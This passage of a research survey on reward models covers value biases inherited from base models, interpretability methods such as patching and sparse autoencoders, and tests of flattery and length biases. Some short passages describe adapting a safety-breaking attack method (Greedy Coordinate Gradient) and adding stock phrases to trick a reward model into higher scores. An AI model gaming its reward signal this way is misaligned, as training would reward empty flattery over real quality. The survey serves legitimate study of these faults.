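| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

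Some of these gaps probably come from the questions. "Which do you rank higher?" lets people rank by importance, which favours the universe. The users also saw pictures, weren't a representative sample, and had no incentive to answer truthfully. None of that readily explains a fall of more than 6,000 places for "Black people". Sexual topics fall in a similar way, which fits the idea that reward models penalise anything that harmful text often mentions. A fuller test would include matched terms for majority groups, to see whether the models penalise some groups more than others.

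### How much comes from the base model

The ten reward models were trained for similar goals and scored well on the same benchmark, so their disagreements need another explanation. Christian and colleagues tried to predict the correlations between the models' token rankings from four kinds of similarity: whether two models shared a base model, whether they shared a developer, how close they were in size, and how close they were on the RewardBench leaderboard.

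Sharing a base model explains 27 percent of the variance on its own, but when a regression includes all four factors, leaderboard rank accounts for almost all of the explained variance. The best-fitting regression keeps only rank and base model, with coefficients of 0.69 and 0.05 respectively, and explains 80 percent of the variance.

Both can be true because the two factors overlap. The three top-ranked models in the sample all start from Gemma 2 27B and the next six all start from Llama, so neighbours on the leaderboard usually share a base model. The figure of 27 percent includes everything that base model shares with rank, while the joint regression assigns most of that shared part to rank. This doesn't show that base models hardly matter, because leaderboard rank is an outcome of training and the base model may be one of its causes. If it is, controlling for rank hides part of the base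 model's influence, but a sample of ten models is too small to tell.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues (2026) approached the problem more directly, using two categories of words from psychology. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Experts had already compiled and validated lists of both. The researchers also varied the question, writing 27 positive versions ("What is the best thing of all time? Please answer in one word only.") and 27 negative ones.

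On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a moderate effect. The Llama-based models favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words (3.67 on average) than agency words (2.33), while the Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

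A second word list, covering five moral concepts, gave less clear results. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. This looks more like a general tendency to rank certain words highly as answers than a value, and the positive questions alone couldn't have shown the difference.

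The split between agency and communion also appears in the token probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in both their chat and pretrained versions, so it exists before anyone trains a reward model.

To see whether preference training removes the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two chat versions, with identical data and settings. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. As the models moved closer, the Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

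They repeated the training with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap. That figure may not hold for other set-ups, because they trained only a small set of added weights, which may preserve more of the base model than full fine-tuning would.

More data may not always be enough. The developer of the love-and-freedom pair used over 630,000 preference pairs, and those models still show a striking gap. However, the developer's method deliberately keeps the base model's ability to generate text. It may therefore also keep more of the base model's biases, which could make this best-known example of the effect an unusually strong one.

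A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. During training on the Skywork data, its gap didn't narrow and, if anything, widened. It still differed from the Llama-based model after 106,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues call this part exploratory, but it means that the threshold for Gemma and Llama doesn't carry over to other base models.

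These experiments are much stronger evidence for inheritance than the regressions, because only the base model changed. They don't show which part of pretraining produced the preference. The researchers also didn't train a policy on any of these reward models, so their statement that the bias shows up meaningfully in chatbots goes beyond what they measured.

### Asking a language model directly

If the preference already exists in the base model, researchers could skip the reward model and read the language model's own probabilities. Christian and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma models with the "greatest thing ever" question and got messier results than with reward models. They report that fine-tuned models overweighted common words such as "The" and "A", but their tables suggest the problem is mostly in pretrained models. "The" was the most likely first token in four of the five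 pretrained Gemmas, while "Love" came first in four of the five fine-tuned chat versions.

"The" ranks highly because it can begin many answers, including "The greatest thing is love", whereas a reward model treats the token as the whole answer. Limiting the comparison to a word list avoids this problem, and the 2026 study found the agency and communion split in token probabilities this way. Subtracting the probabilities for "worst" from those for "best" also helps, and in the newer and larger Gemmas it produces something close to the reward models' scale from love to despair. One advantage of reward models is that their lowest scores reveal taboo and toxic words, which the combined probabilities didn't.

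Researchers more often give chat models a survey. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much the answers depend on the format. They gave five leading chat models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They then changed the format without changing the meaning, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the text of the chosen option instead of its number.

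On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114. Changing the format often shifted the models' answers by more than that, so a researcher could place a model closer to one country or another just by reordering the options. Khan and colleagues also re-ran an earlier study in which models had to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another. The earlier study's main findings didn't hold up once indifference was an option.

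Exhaustive token search improves on a survey because a reward model can't refuse to answer and there is no list of options whose order could affect the result. But all 54 questions in the 2026 study are variations on one theme, so consistent results across them show only that small changes of wording don't matter much. That leaves open whether a model would favour freedom over love if a user asked for advice about a job or a marriage.

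### From one word to longer answers

Most preference data consists of full replies, so a reward model's scores for one-word answers may be poor predictors of how it scores a paragraph.

Christian and colleagues offer some evidence against this. There are far too many longer answers to score them all, so they adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method other researchers developed to find text that breaks chatbots' safety training. It starts from a string of tokens, uses the network's gradients to work out which replacements would raise the score most, swaps one in, and repeats, keeping the number of tokens fixed. They ran it on the Gemma-based model from the table above.

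Love and life again scored highest for "greatest", and regret and despair scored highest for "worst". With longer strings, the search found some answers that praise love and others that call the question subjective. Most of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical. One for "best thing ever" ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", and one for "worst thing ever" ends "This famous response WINS!" Strings of meaningless code scored lowest for both questions.

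In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues answer the objection about one-word answers by pointing to this search and to the 54 questions. They describe the search as preliminary evidence. It covers one model and looks only for the highest possible score, so it doesn't show how the model scores ordinary replies. It also found that "LOVE" scores 4.56 on its own but 9.05 with asterisks on either side, the marks that make text bold. Taken literally, that means labellers would choose the version with asterisks 99 times in a hundred. Because the word is the same in both versions, the difference comes from formatting, which could easily outweigh values in longer answers too.

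Scoring sentences and full replies directly is the better check. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, did an early version of this for politics. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and similar in style and length. Three open reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The difference was greater in the larger models, although these also had different training data.

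The lean varied by topic. It was strongest on climate change and animal rights, while on taxation the models slightly favoured the right-leaning statements. A language model wrote the pairs and may have argued one side better than the other. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that generated text can introduce biases.

They also trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using datasets on science, Wikipedia entries and everyday facts. The models still leaned left in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and model size. The researchers had removed the little political content they found, and a simple model of word sequences suggested that style could explain the result for only one of the four datasets. They didn't settle where the lean came from. The later work on Llama and Gemma makes inheritance from pretraining an obvious candidate, but it didn't test political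 statements.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions reward models reflect. Elle had seven open reward models score every option in 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls, then converted the scores for each question into percentages. Elle measured a model's alignment with a group by how close these percentages came to the group's actual answers. The models matched some groups better than others, and the ranking of groups was similar across models (the average rank correlation was 0.67). They came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education.

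This result should be interpreted with caution because the measure favours models with weak preferences. Suppose a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over four ordered options. A model that scores all four equally gets an alignment of 0.83. A model that scores the group's favourite option 5 points above the others gets only 0.68, even though it agrees with the largest share of the group. If several reward models score all the options nearly equally, they will all come closest to the most evenly divided groups, whatever those groups believe. This could explain some of the agreement between models.

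Elle also tested for stereotypes, and the models differed. In one test, they ranked a stereotyped continuation of a sentence against an anti-stereotyped one and an irrelevant one. UltraRM usually preferred the stereotype, while three others were roughly indifferent, which suggests that they had trouble with the task. Adding a description of the person whose views the model should reflect hardly changed its alignment, and most models did better without it. Reward models are convenient to query because they don't depend on instructions, but this also makes them difficult to steer. However, these were older models, and Elle collected most of the data in 2024.

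Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to ordinary use, *EVALUESTEER*. They took questions people had asked chatbots and had GPT-4o write replies that implied opposite positions on a statement from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. They then rewrote the replies to vary their length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Human checkers judged 98.6 percent of a sample valid. Two trained reward models and four judge models compared the replies.

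Without any information about the user, the graders strongly favored secular values and preferred long and confident replies. A full profile of the user's values and tastes raised the best grader's accuracy from 42 to about 75 percent. Accuracy passed 99 percent with only the relevant parts of the profile, partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only the questions that GPT-4.1 got right under those conditions.

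When a user's values favored one reply and their preferred style favored the other, the graders tended to pick the one that matched the style. Exhaustive token search can't detect this, because a single word leaves little room for style to vary. It can show that one reward model ranks freedom above love and another does the reverse, but how much that preference affects the score of a full reply depends on the reply's other features, such as style.

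## Probing the internal representations of reward models

Two full replies differ in many ways, so their scores don't show which difference made one reply score higher. Anyone with the reward model's weights can also examine how it computes a score from the text.

### Why a single score is easier to take apart

Most tools for examining the inside of a language model work backwards from its output. The model outputs a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so a researcher first has to choose which token to explain. A reward model outputs only one number, so there is no such choice to make. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library that adapts these tools to reward models and builds all of them around the scoring layer.

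A language model represents each token as a vector (4,096 numbers in the models below) and updates it layer by layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector.

The scoring layer takes the last vector at the final token, h, and computes

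$$r = w\cdot h + b$$

where w is a fixed vector of weights and b is a constant. The score depends only on how far h extends along w, so w is known as the reward direction. Since h is the sum of everything the layers have added, the score is a sum too:

$$r = w\cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\big(w\cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w\cdot \text{mlp}_\ell\big) + b$$

Here h_embed is the token's starting vector, and attn_ℓ and mlp_ℓ are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of layer ℓ. If b is zero and a two-layer model gives an answer a score of 2.3, the starting vector might contribute 0.1, the first layer's attention 0.3 and its MLP −0.2, and the second layer's attention 0.5 and its MLP 1.6.

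These models normalise h just before scoring it, which involves dividing it by a measure of its size. For a single text, the divisor is a known number, so dividing every term by it keeps the split exact. But two answers usually have different divisors, which can account for part of the gap between their scores. Nadaf leaves this step out of the projections and accepts a small inconsistency with the real score.

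Preference pairs are also convenient for this work. Many interpretability methods need a second input for comparison, which researchers often have to construct. With a reward model, they can use the rejected answer.

### Following the score through the layers

The simplest of these tools applies the scoring layer to the hidden state at each layer ℓ, computing w·h_ℓ + b for both answers in a pair and taking the difference. Nadaf defines the depth at which a preference forms as the first layer where this difference has the same sign as its final value and at least half its magnitude.

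Nadaf ran this on about 695 pairs from RewardBench with two open reward models, each with 32 layers. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has an ordinary scoring layer. ArmoRM produces 19 separate ratings and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. Because it has no single reward direction, Nadaf used the average of its 19 directions.

| Type of pair | Skywork: depth (± standard deviation) | ArmoRM: depth (± standard deviation) |
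|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

In Skywork, the preference forms about nine tenths of the way through the network, at around layer 29. In ArmoRM, it forms earlier on average, and the depth varies much more from pair to pair. Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's multiple ratings, which is plausible. But ArmoRM's actual score does not come from the average of the 19 directions, so the figures for ArmoRM may partly reflect the use of that average as an approximation.

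Despite the Skywork figure, the model may work out which answer is better before layer 29. The training loss depends only on the last vector, so earlier layers don't have to write their results along the reward direction. A middle layer could use another direction to represent that an answer is wrong, which the projection would miss, and a late layer could then convert this into a lower score.

Some evidence suggests that half of a model's layers can be enough to judge answers. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed the upper half of a Llama model and trained the remaining layers to score answers. The resulting reward model did slightly better than Skywork on a benchmark. They retrained the layers they kept, so this doesn't show which layers Skywork uses to judge answers.

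Component attribution, the next tool, calculates each term in the sum above. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. Skywork's top ten hardly changed between types of pair, and Nadaf concludes that it uses the same circuits for all of them. However, late layers may dominate for almost any text, because they are where the model converts earlier computations into a score. A shared top ten therefore doesn't show that Skywork scores safety and helpfulness in the same way.

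### Attribution and causal effect

Attribution measures what a component adds directly to the score, which can differ from how much the score depends on that component. Suppose an early layer detects a factual error and records it in a direction orthogonal to w, and a later layer reads this and subtracts 3 points from the score. Attribution assigns 0 to the early layer and −3 to the later one, even though the later layer would not have subtracted the points without the early one.

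Activation patching measures how much a reward model's score depends on one of its components. A researcher runs the model on the preferred answer, replaces the component's output with its output for the rejected answer, and lets the rest of the network run. The resulting change in the score is the component's effect, which can be smaller than its attribution if another component compensates for the change.

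Nadaf patched all 64 components of each model and compared the results with attribution. For one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the two methods pick out opposite ends of the network:

| Largest by attribution | Points | Largest by patching | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last MLP | 5.60 | First MLP | 30.31 |
| Second-to-last MLP | 1.90 | Second MLP | 11.53 |
| Third-to-last MLP | 0.91 | First attention part | 6.09 |

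The late MLPs had almost no effect when patched. Nadaf ranked all 64 components by attribution and by patching effect, and found a Spearman correlation of −0.445 for this pair, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings match and −1 means one reverses the other. The average over three pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Nadaf's main conclusion is that attribution does not predict causal importance. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, because parallel paths compensate if a late MLP changes, whereas nothing downstream can repair damage to the early layers.

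This explanation can't work for the last MLP, because no component comes after it. Its output at the final token goes straight into h. Apart from normalisation, replacing it with the output from the rejected answer should change the score by exactly the amount attribution gives, so the patching effect should have been about 5.6 points.

A more likely explanation is how the library handles answers of different lengths. It matches the two texts position by position from the start and copies values only up to the length of the shorter one. If the preferred answer is longer, the copying stops before its final token, where the model computes the score, so patching the last MLP has no effect. If the preferred answer is shorter, its final token receives a value from the middle of the other answer. Patching early layers still has large effects because attention carries their altered outputs forward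 to the final token.

The size of the early effects also suggests a problem. The two answers in Skywork's helpfulness pairs differed by 6.4 points on average, but patching the first MLP moved the score by almost five times as much, far more than replacing the whole preferred answer with the rejected one normally would. The first MLP works on representations that are still close to individual words, so swapping its outputs between unrelated positions probably has much the same effect as scrambling the text.

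The general warning is right, since attribution leaves out indirect effects by design, but these correlations are poor evidence of the size of the gap. The study is a single-author preprint, and the patching test used only one pair of each type. Nadaf describes the individual figures as point estimates. Patching all the components for one pair took about 30 minutes, compared with 10 seconds for attribution, so a large test would be slow. A better test would use answers of equal length that differ in one word, so that each position in one answer corresponds to a position in the other.

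Even a well-aligned patch supports only limited conclusions. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to models that read computer code, repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's caution that patching gives evidence of a causal contribution in one set-up but doesn't fully explain a model's algorithm.

### Directions for known concepts

To find out whether a reward model gives higher scores to text with a certain quality, such as flattery or formality, researchers look for a direction in the residual stream that represents that concept. Knowing that layer 29 raised a score is of little help here. Researchers write pairs of texts that differ in the concept, such as a formal and an informal reply, record the internal vectors, and extract the direction v that separates the two groups. The cosine between v and the reward direction measures how closely they align, from −1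 to 1. To test for a causal effect, researchers can add a multiple of v to the residual stream and see how the score changes.

Nadaf did this for six concepts. The slope is the number of points the score gains for each unit of v added.

| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Skywork: slope | ArmoRM: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 |
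| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 |

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so Skywork's values are far above chance. But confidence and hedging are near opposites, and both raise the score by similar amounts. The six directions may therefore share a component that has little to do with their labels, for example if one text in each pair was closer to a typical chatbot reply. Comparing them with directions from neutral contrasts, such as two topics, would show how much of the alignment is specific to each concept.

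In Skywork, every slope is between 2.8 and 3 times the corresponding cosine, so the causal test adds little to the geometric one. One would expect this if the researcher adds v near the end of the network, where little computation is left to change the result.

The concept results also conflict with Nadaf's behavioural tests, in which Skywork gave lower scores to longer, more confident and more sycophantic answers. Those tests used only two or three pairs per bias, too few to show which method is right. Still, a positive cosine for "agreement" isn't enough to conclude that a reward model rewards sycophancy.

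*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether a single direction captures a property. It trains a linear classifier on a reward model's internal vectors, removes the direction the classifier found, and trains another. It measures each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. In a Skywork model built on Llama, removing one direction lowered the AUC from 0.999 to 0.587 for length and from 0.869 to 0.524 for expressions of uncertainty. So one direction holds most of the linearly readable information about each property.

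The same test was much less successful at separating answers that agree with a user's false claim from answers that agree with a true one. The AUC was 0.613 for this Skywork model and 0.491 for an older one built on DeBERTa. This suggests that the models represent agreement more clearly than whether the user is right, at least in a form that a linear classifier can find. Even a high AUC wouldn't show that the score depends on the property, because a network can represent information it doesn't use.

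### Sparse autoencoders

Concept directions require the researcher to think of the concept first, as did the hand-written test answers that exhaustive token search replaced. A sparse autoencoder is a way to find directions without naming them in advance. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few of them:

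$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + c$$

Here d_i is a direction in the dictionary, f_i is how strongly that direction is active in this text, and c is a constant vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most of the f_i at zero. Researchers then read the texts that most strongly activate a feature and try to identify what those texts have in common.

If the autoencoder reconstructs the last vector, a feature contributes f_i(w·d_i) to the score, where f_i is its activation. A feature with an activation of 4 and a w·d_i of −0.5 lowers the score by 2 points. Because w·d_i is the same for every text, one can use it to rank all the features in the dictionary without scoring any texts. Nadaf's library includes this calculation, but he hasn't yet run the experiment.

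Most autoencoders are trained on a middle layer, where the formula doesn't hold because later layers still transform the features. The direct method there is to remove a feature, run the remaining layers, and measure the change in the score.

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to a reward model built on GPT-J, an open language model. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, in *early experiments in reward model interpretation*, had already applied autoencoders to models tuned with RLHF, but they were looking for traces of the reward inside the policy.

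Riggs and Brinkmann trained autoencoders on six layers, with about 32,000 features each. Removing every feature in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects with gradients, then measured the 300 largest by removing those features. One feature was active on "know" in "I don't know". Removing it raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected answer's score unchanged, because the feature wasn't active there.

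Other features responded to web addresses, repeated text and polite stock phrases. Riggs used these to come up with ways to trick the reward model. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised its score. Conceding that the user was right also raised the score. Removing the relevant features lowered these scores but usually didn't undo the whole increase.

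In the post's comments, a reader asked whether one could find the same flaws by reading high-scoring answers and testing guesses. Riggs had not made that comparison. He thought features would help isolate an effect, since someone who shortens an answer to test for length may also remove its punctuation without noticing. Another reader pointed out that the invented prompts might show only that the model handles unusual text badly. Riggs agreed that this was likely for the thank-you example, because as far as he knew no assistant reply in the training data used that phrase. He also thought the reward model was poor.

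In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied safety in reward models that they trained from Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using about 102,000 preference pairs. Their autoencoder read the residual stream three quarters of the way through the network and had 16,384 features, at most 64 of them active at once. They trained it first on general web text and then on only the last token of each sentence in the safety data.

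To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activation over all the chosen answers (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻) and calculated

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant C, an average over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the top features' relevance to safety from 1 to 5. On a random sample of 500 features, it gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80 percent of the time and never differed from them by more than 2 points. Features with a large s_i mostly got ratings near 5, while randomly chosen features had ratings spread across the scale. Shi and colleagues ended up with 32 safety features.

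Feature labels can be hard to interpret. For example, GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature, number 1472, as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet its s_i is 0.59, which means it was at least 3.9 times as active in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones. A feature for promoting harm should be more active in the rejected answers. Feature 1472 may instead respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals that explain what is wrong with a request.

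The formula also compares activations only with the labels in the data, not with the reward model's score, so a feature could be far more active in chosen answers and have no effect on the reward. Shi and colleagues used the features to choose which preference pairs to relabel or remove, and retraining on the altered data mainly changed the reward models' accuracy on safety. This is good evidence that the features pick out pairs relevant to safety, but not that the original reward model based its scores on them.

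### An autoencoder inside the reward model

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by making the features part of the calculation. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a pretrained Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of web text. Then they discarded every layer above it, froze the part of the autoencoder that computes the feature activations, and attached a new scoring layer directly to these activations. Finally, they trained the scoring layer and the remaining lower layers on the Skywork preference data, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The score is

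$$r = \sum_i f_i\, u_i$$

where u_i is the learned weight of feature i. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter model, there are 65,536 features and at most 192 can be active, so every score is a sum of at most 192 terms. No later layer can compensate for a change or reverse its effect. Removing a term lowers the score by exactly the amount of the term, and attribution and causal effect agree at this level.

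Some of the weights look sensible. Features that GPT-4o labelled as calculations and programming, and as ethical considerations, had positive weights (0.00080 and 0.00071), while those it labelled as offensive language and as harmful advice had negative weights (−0.00083 and −0.00088). But the labels are less reliable than the computed weights. One example text for the ethics feature is a stock closing line that invites further questions and has nothing to do with ethics, so some of that feature's positive weight may reflect a reward for a typical assistant phrase.

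Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could adjust the reward model by hand. They picked the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset, multiplied its weight, and scored another dataset. The scores of good answers to safety questions rose, while other scores hardly changed. Changing a weight can't affect answers in which the feature is inactive, so the test mainly shows that the feature was active where they wanted it. The test's best evidence is that the scores of bad answers to the same safety questions hardly changed.

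The readable structure doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, this model scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for the Skywork model that Nadaf examined. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with random initial weights reduced the score to 68.4, so the learned features help. Newer reward models score considerably higher, and it isn't known whether this design could match them. The design also makes only the last step readable. The retrained lower layers, which determine which features become active, are as opaque as before.

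### Scores that change under paraphrase

If a reward model responds to meaning, rewording both answers in a pair should not change which one it scores higher. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines instability as a flip in the reward model's ranking after a change of wording that would not change which answer people prefer. The study looks for the cause in the features of a sparse autoencoder.

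To produce such cases, the researchers took pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly. They used gradients to find the words that most influenced each score, then had GPT-4o rewrite those words without changing the meaning. They repeated this until the ranking flipped. This shows that a paraphrase can flip a ranking, but not how often an ordinary paraphrase would.

Some rewrites also change more than the wording. In one example, the better answer says that the user seems to drink to calm down. Its rewrite opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding". People might reasonably like the rewrite less, but probably not enough to prefer the worse answer, which expresses pleasure that the user enjoys drinking.

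The researchers then trained a small classifier to tell original pairs from rewritten pairs, using activations from layer 12 averaged over each answer. On a set of harmlessness comparisons, the classifier was right 51 to 56 percent of the time across four reward models with raw activations, and 92 to 95 percent with autoencoder features. The difference was smaller on questions about factual truth, where it was right 68 to 82 percent of the time with raw activations and 79 to 96 percent with features.

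The study attributes the flips to "unstable features" that the raw vectors hide. But the features are calculated from the raw vectors, so they can't contain any new information. Part of their advantage may come from when the averaging happens. The autoencoder identifies features at each token before averaging, whereas averaging the raw vectors blurs the tokens together. The classifier could also be recognising GPT-4o's style of rewriting. Comparing paraphrases that flipped the ranking with paraphrases that didn't would be a more direct test of what causes the flips.

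The attempts at repair are more informative, because they intervene on the features. One method suppresses the features that the rewrites activate most. Another leaves the reward model alone and learns a correction to its score from all the features. These are the results for the harmlessness pairs, in percent correct:

| Reward model and method | Rewritten pairs | Original pairs | RewardBench 2 |
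|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Llama 8B), no repair | 0 | 100 | 87.0 |
| with features suppressed | 29.5 | 85.8 | 81.4 |
| with learned correction | 20.5 | 93.8 | 87.1 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen 4B), no repair | 0 | 100 | 83.0 |
| with features suppressed | 44.0 | 76.8 | 59.6 |
| with learned correction | 33.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The zeros and hundreds result from how the researchers chose the pairs. On the harmlessness paraphrases, neither method restores even half of the flipped rankings. Suppressing features also does serious damage elsewhere, especially in the Qwen-based model, so those features must have had legitimate uses. The learned correction does better on the factual questions, where it restores 52 to 82 percent of the flipped rankings and spoils few of the original ones. A classifier can detect the harmlessness paraphrases very reliably, but a repair based on the same features mostly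 fails, which suggests that many of the features that identify a paraphrase are not the ones that flip the ranking.

*SteerRM* (2026) applies a similar approach to formatting. It uses pairs of answers that differ in format or style to find the features related to formatting, then suppresses those features when an existing reward model scores new text.

### Representations of the reward model or of the policy

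All these features and directions come from the reward model, but the policy probably shares many of the concepts. Zhang and colleagues learned their dictionary from a model that had not been trained on preference pairs, and its features were still useful for scoring answers. *SparseRM* (2025) similarly finds features related to preferences in a general language model and trains only a small scoring layer on top of them. These results, and the evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models, make it likely that a policy with the same base also represents concepts such as politeness, refusals and harmful advice.

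In a reward model, preference training mostly adds weights on these concepts. The policy has no reward direction, so it has no direct counterpart to these weights. A penalty on text that the policy never writes during training may not affect it at all. The policy can also represent a concept because it needs to understand the user, whether or not training rewarded that concept.

Some of what these methods find may reflect the preference data rather than either network. The formula in Shi and colleagues' study depends on which answers the labellers chose, so it describes the preference data in terms of the reward model's features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* applies autoencoders directly to seven preference datasets to find out which preferences the data can measure and which ones the labellers expressed. This approach can be used to study what people rewarded without relying on how well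 a reward model learned it.

Riggs and Brinkmann raised a related doubt about their own project. If researchers can find a feature for honesty, they could look for it in the chatbot and switch it on there, which would make both the reward model and RLHF unnecessary. Examining the chatbot is the more direct way to learn how it represents honesty, but the reward model is the better place to look for what training pushed towards, including pressures that had little visible effect on the chatbot.

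Showing that a policy learned a concept such as agreement from its rewards would require an intervention. Nadaf proposes removing the concept from the reward direction and then training a policy against the edited reward model. That policy could be compared with one trained against the original reward model, but Nadaf lists this experiment as an open question. Outsiders could try it only with open models, since every method here needs the reward model's weights.

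## Experiments that locate faults in reward models

Anyone who can get scores from a reward model can look for faults in it, even without its weights. The usual method is to change one thing about an answer, such as how flattering it is, and score it again. If the more flattering version scores higher, that may or may not be a fault, depending on which version people prefer. The test therefore also needs human judgements or a substitute for them.

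### Changing one attribute at a time

Comparing existing answers can be misleading. If flattering answers also tend to be longer, a reward model may score them higher because of their length. Researchers therefore make counterfactual pairs, in which two answers to the same prompt differ in a single attribute. They usually tell a language model to change that attribute in an existing answer and leave everything else alone.

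A language model asked to change one feature of a text may change others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* how this can distort a result. They misspelled some of the words in film reviews that begin with a vowel, but not in those that begin with a consonant. An opening vowel should have no effect on the score. One misspelled review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Taken at face value, this rise suggests that the opening vowel had lowered the score by 2 points.

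Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel again, but the spelling stayed correct and so did the score of −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the right result, which is no effect. For an answer y that has the attribute, the estimate is

$$\hat{\delta} = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

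where Re(y, 0) is the rewriter's version without the attribute and Re(·, 1) restores it. As the researchers misspelled more words, the estimate from a single rewrite drifted further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The unwanted changes cancel on average if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. Spelling corrections meet the first condition because GPT-4o makes them in both directions. Length is harder to isolate because a rewriter has to add something to lengthen an answer and may drop a fact to shorten it, so the two versions can differ in content as well as length.

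In tests on real reward models, simple comparisons of existing answers gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. They also tested a reward model whose developers had tried to fix several biases in an earlier one, including length. The newer model had improved less than the simple comparison implied, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

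### Flattery, length and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test five chatbot habits: wordiness, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each habit, they made 100 pairs of answers, collected three human judgements per pair and took the majority as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, then scored the same pairs.

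On average, the reward models' scores conflicted with the human majority's preference on 39.4 percent of pairs. The rate was more than half for vagueness and jargon but only about 15 percent for lists. The models scored the wordier version higher 60.1 percent of the time and the version with a list higher 89.5 percent of the time. People mostly preferred the version with a list too. The models scored the flattering version higher about as often as people preferred it, though not always in the same pairs.

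These disagreement rates need a baseline. Flipping a coin would give 50 percent, and a second panel of three people would also disagree with the first on some pairs. Where people are evenly divided, as they roughly were over flattery, a rate near 40 percent may reflect disagreement among people as much as faults in the reward models.

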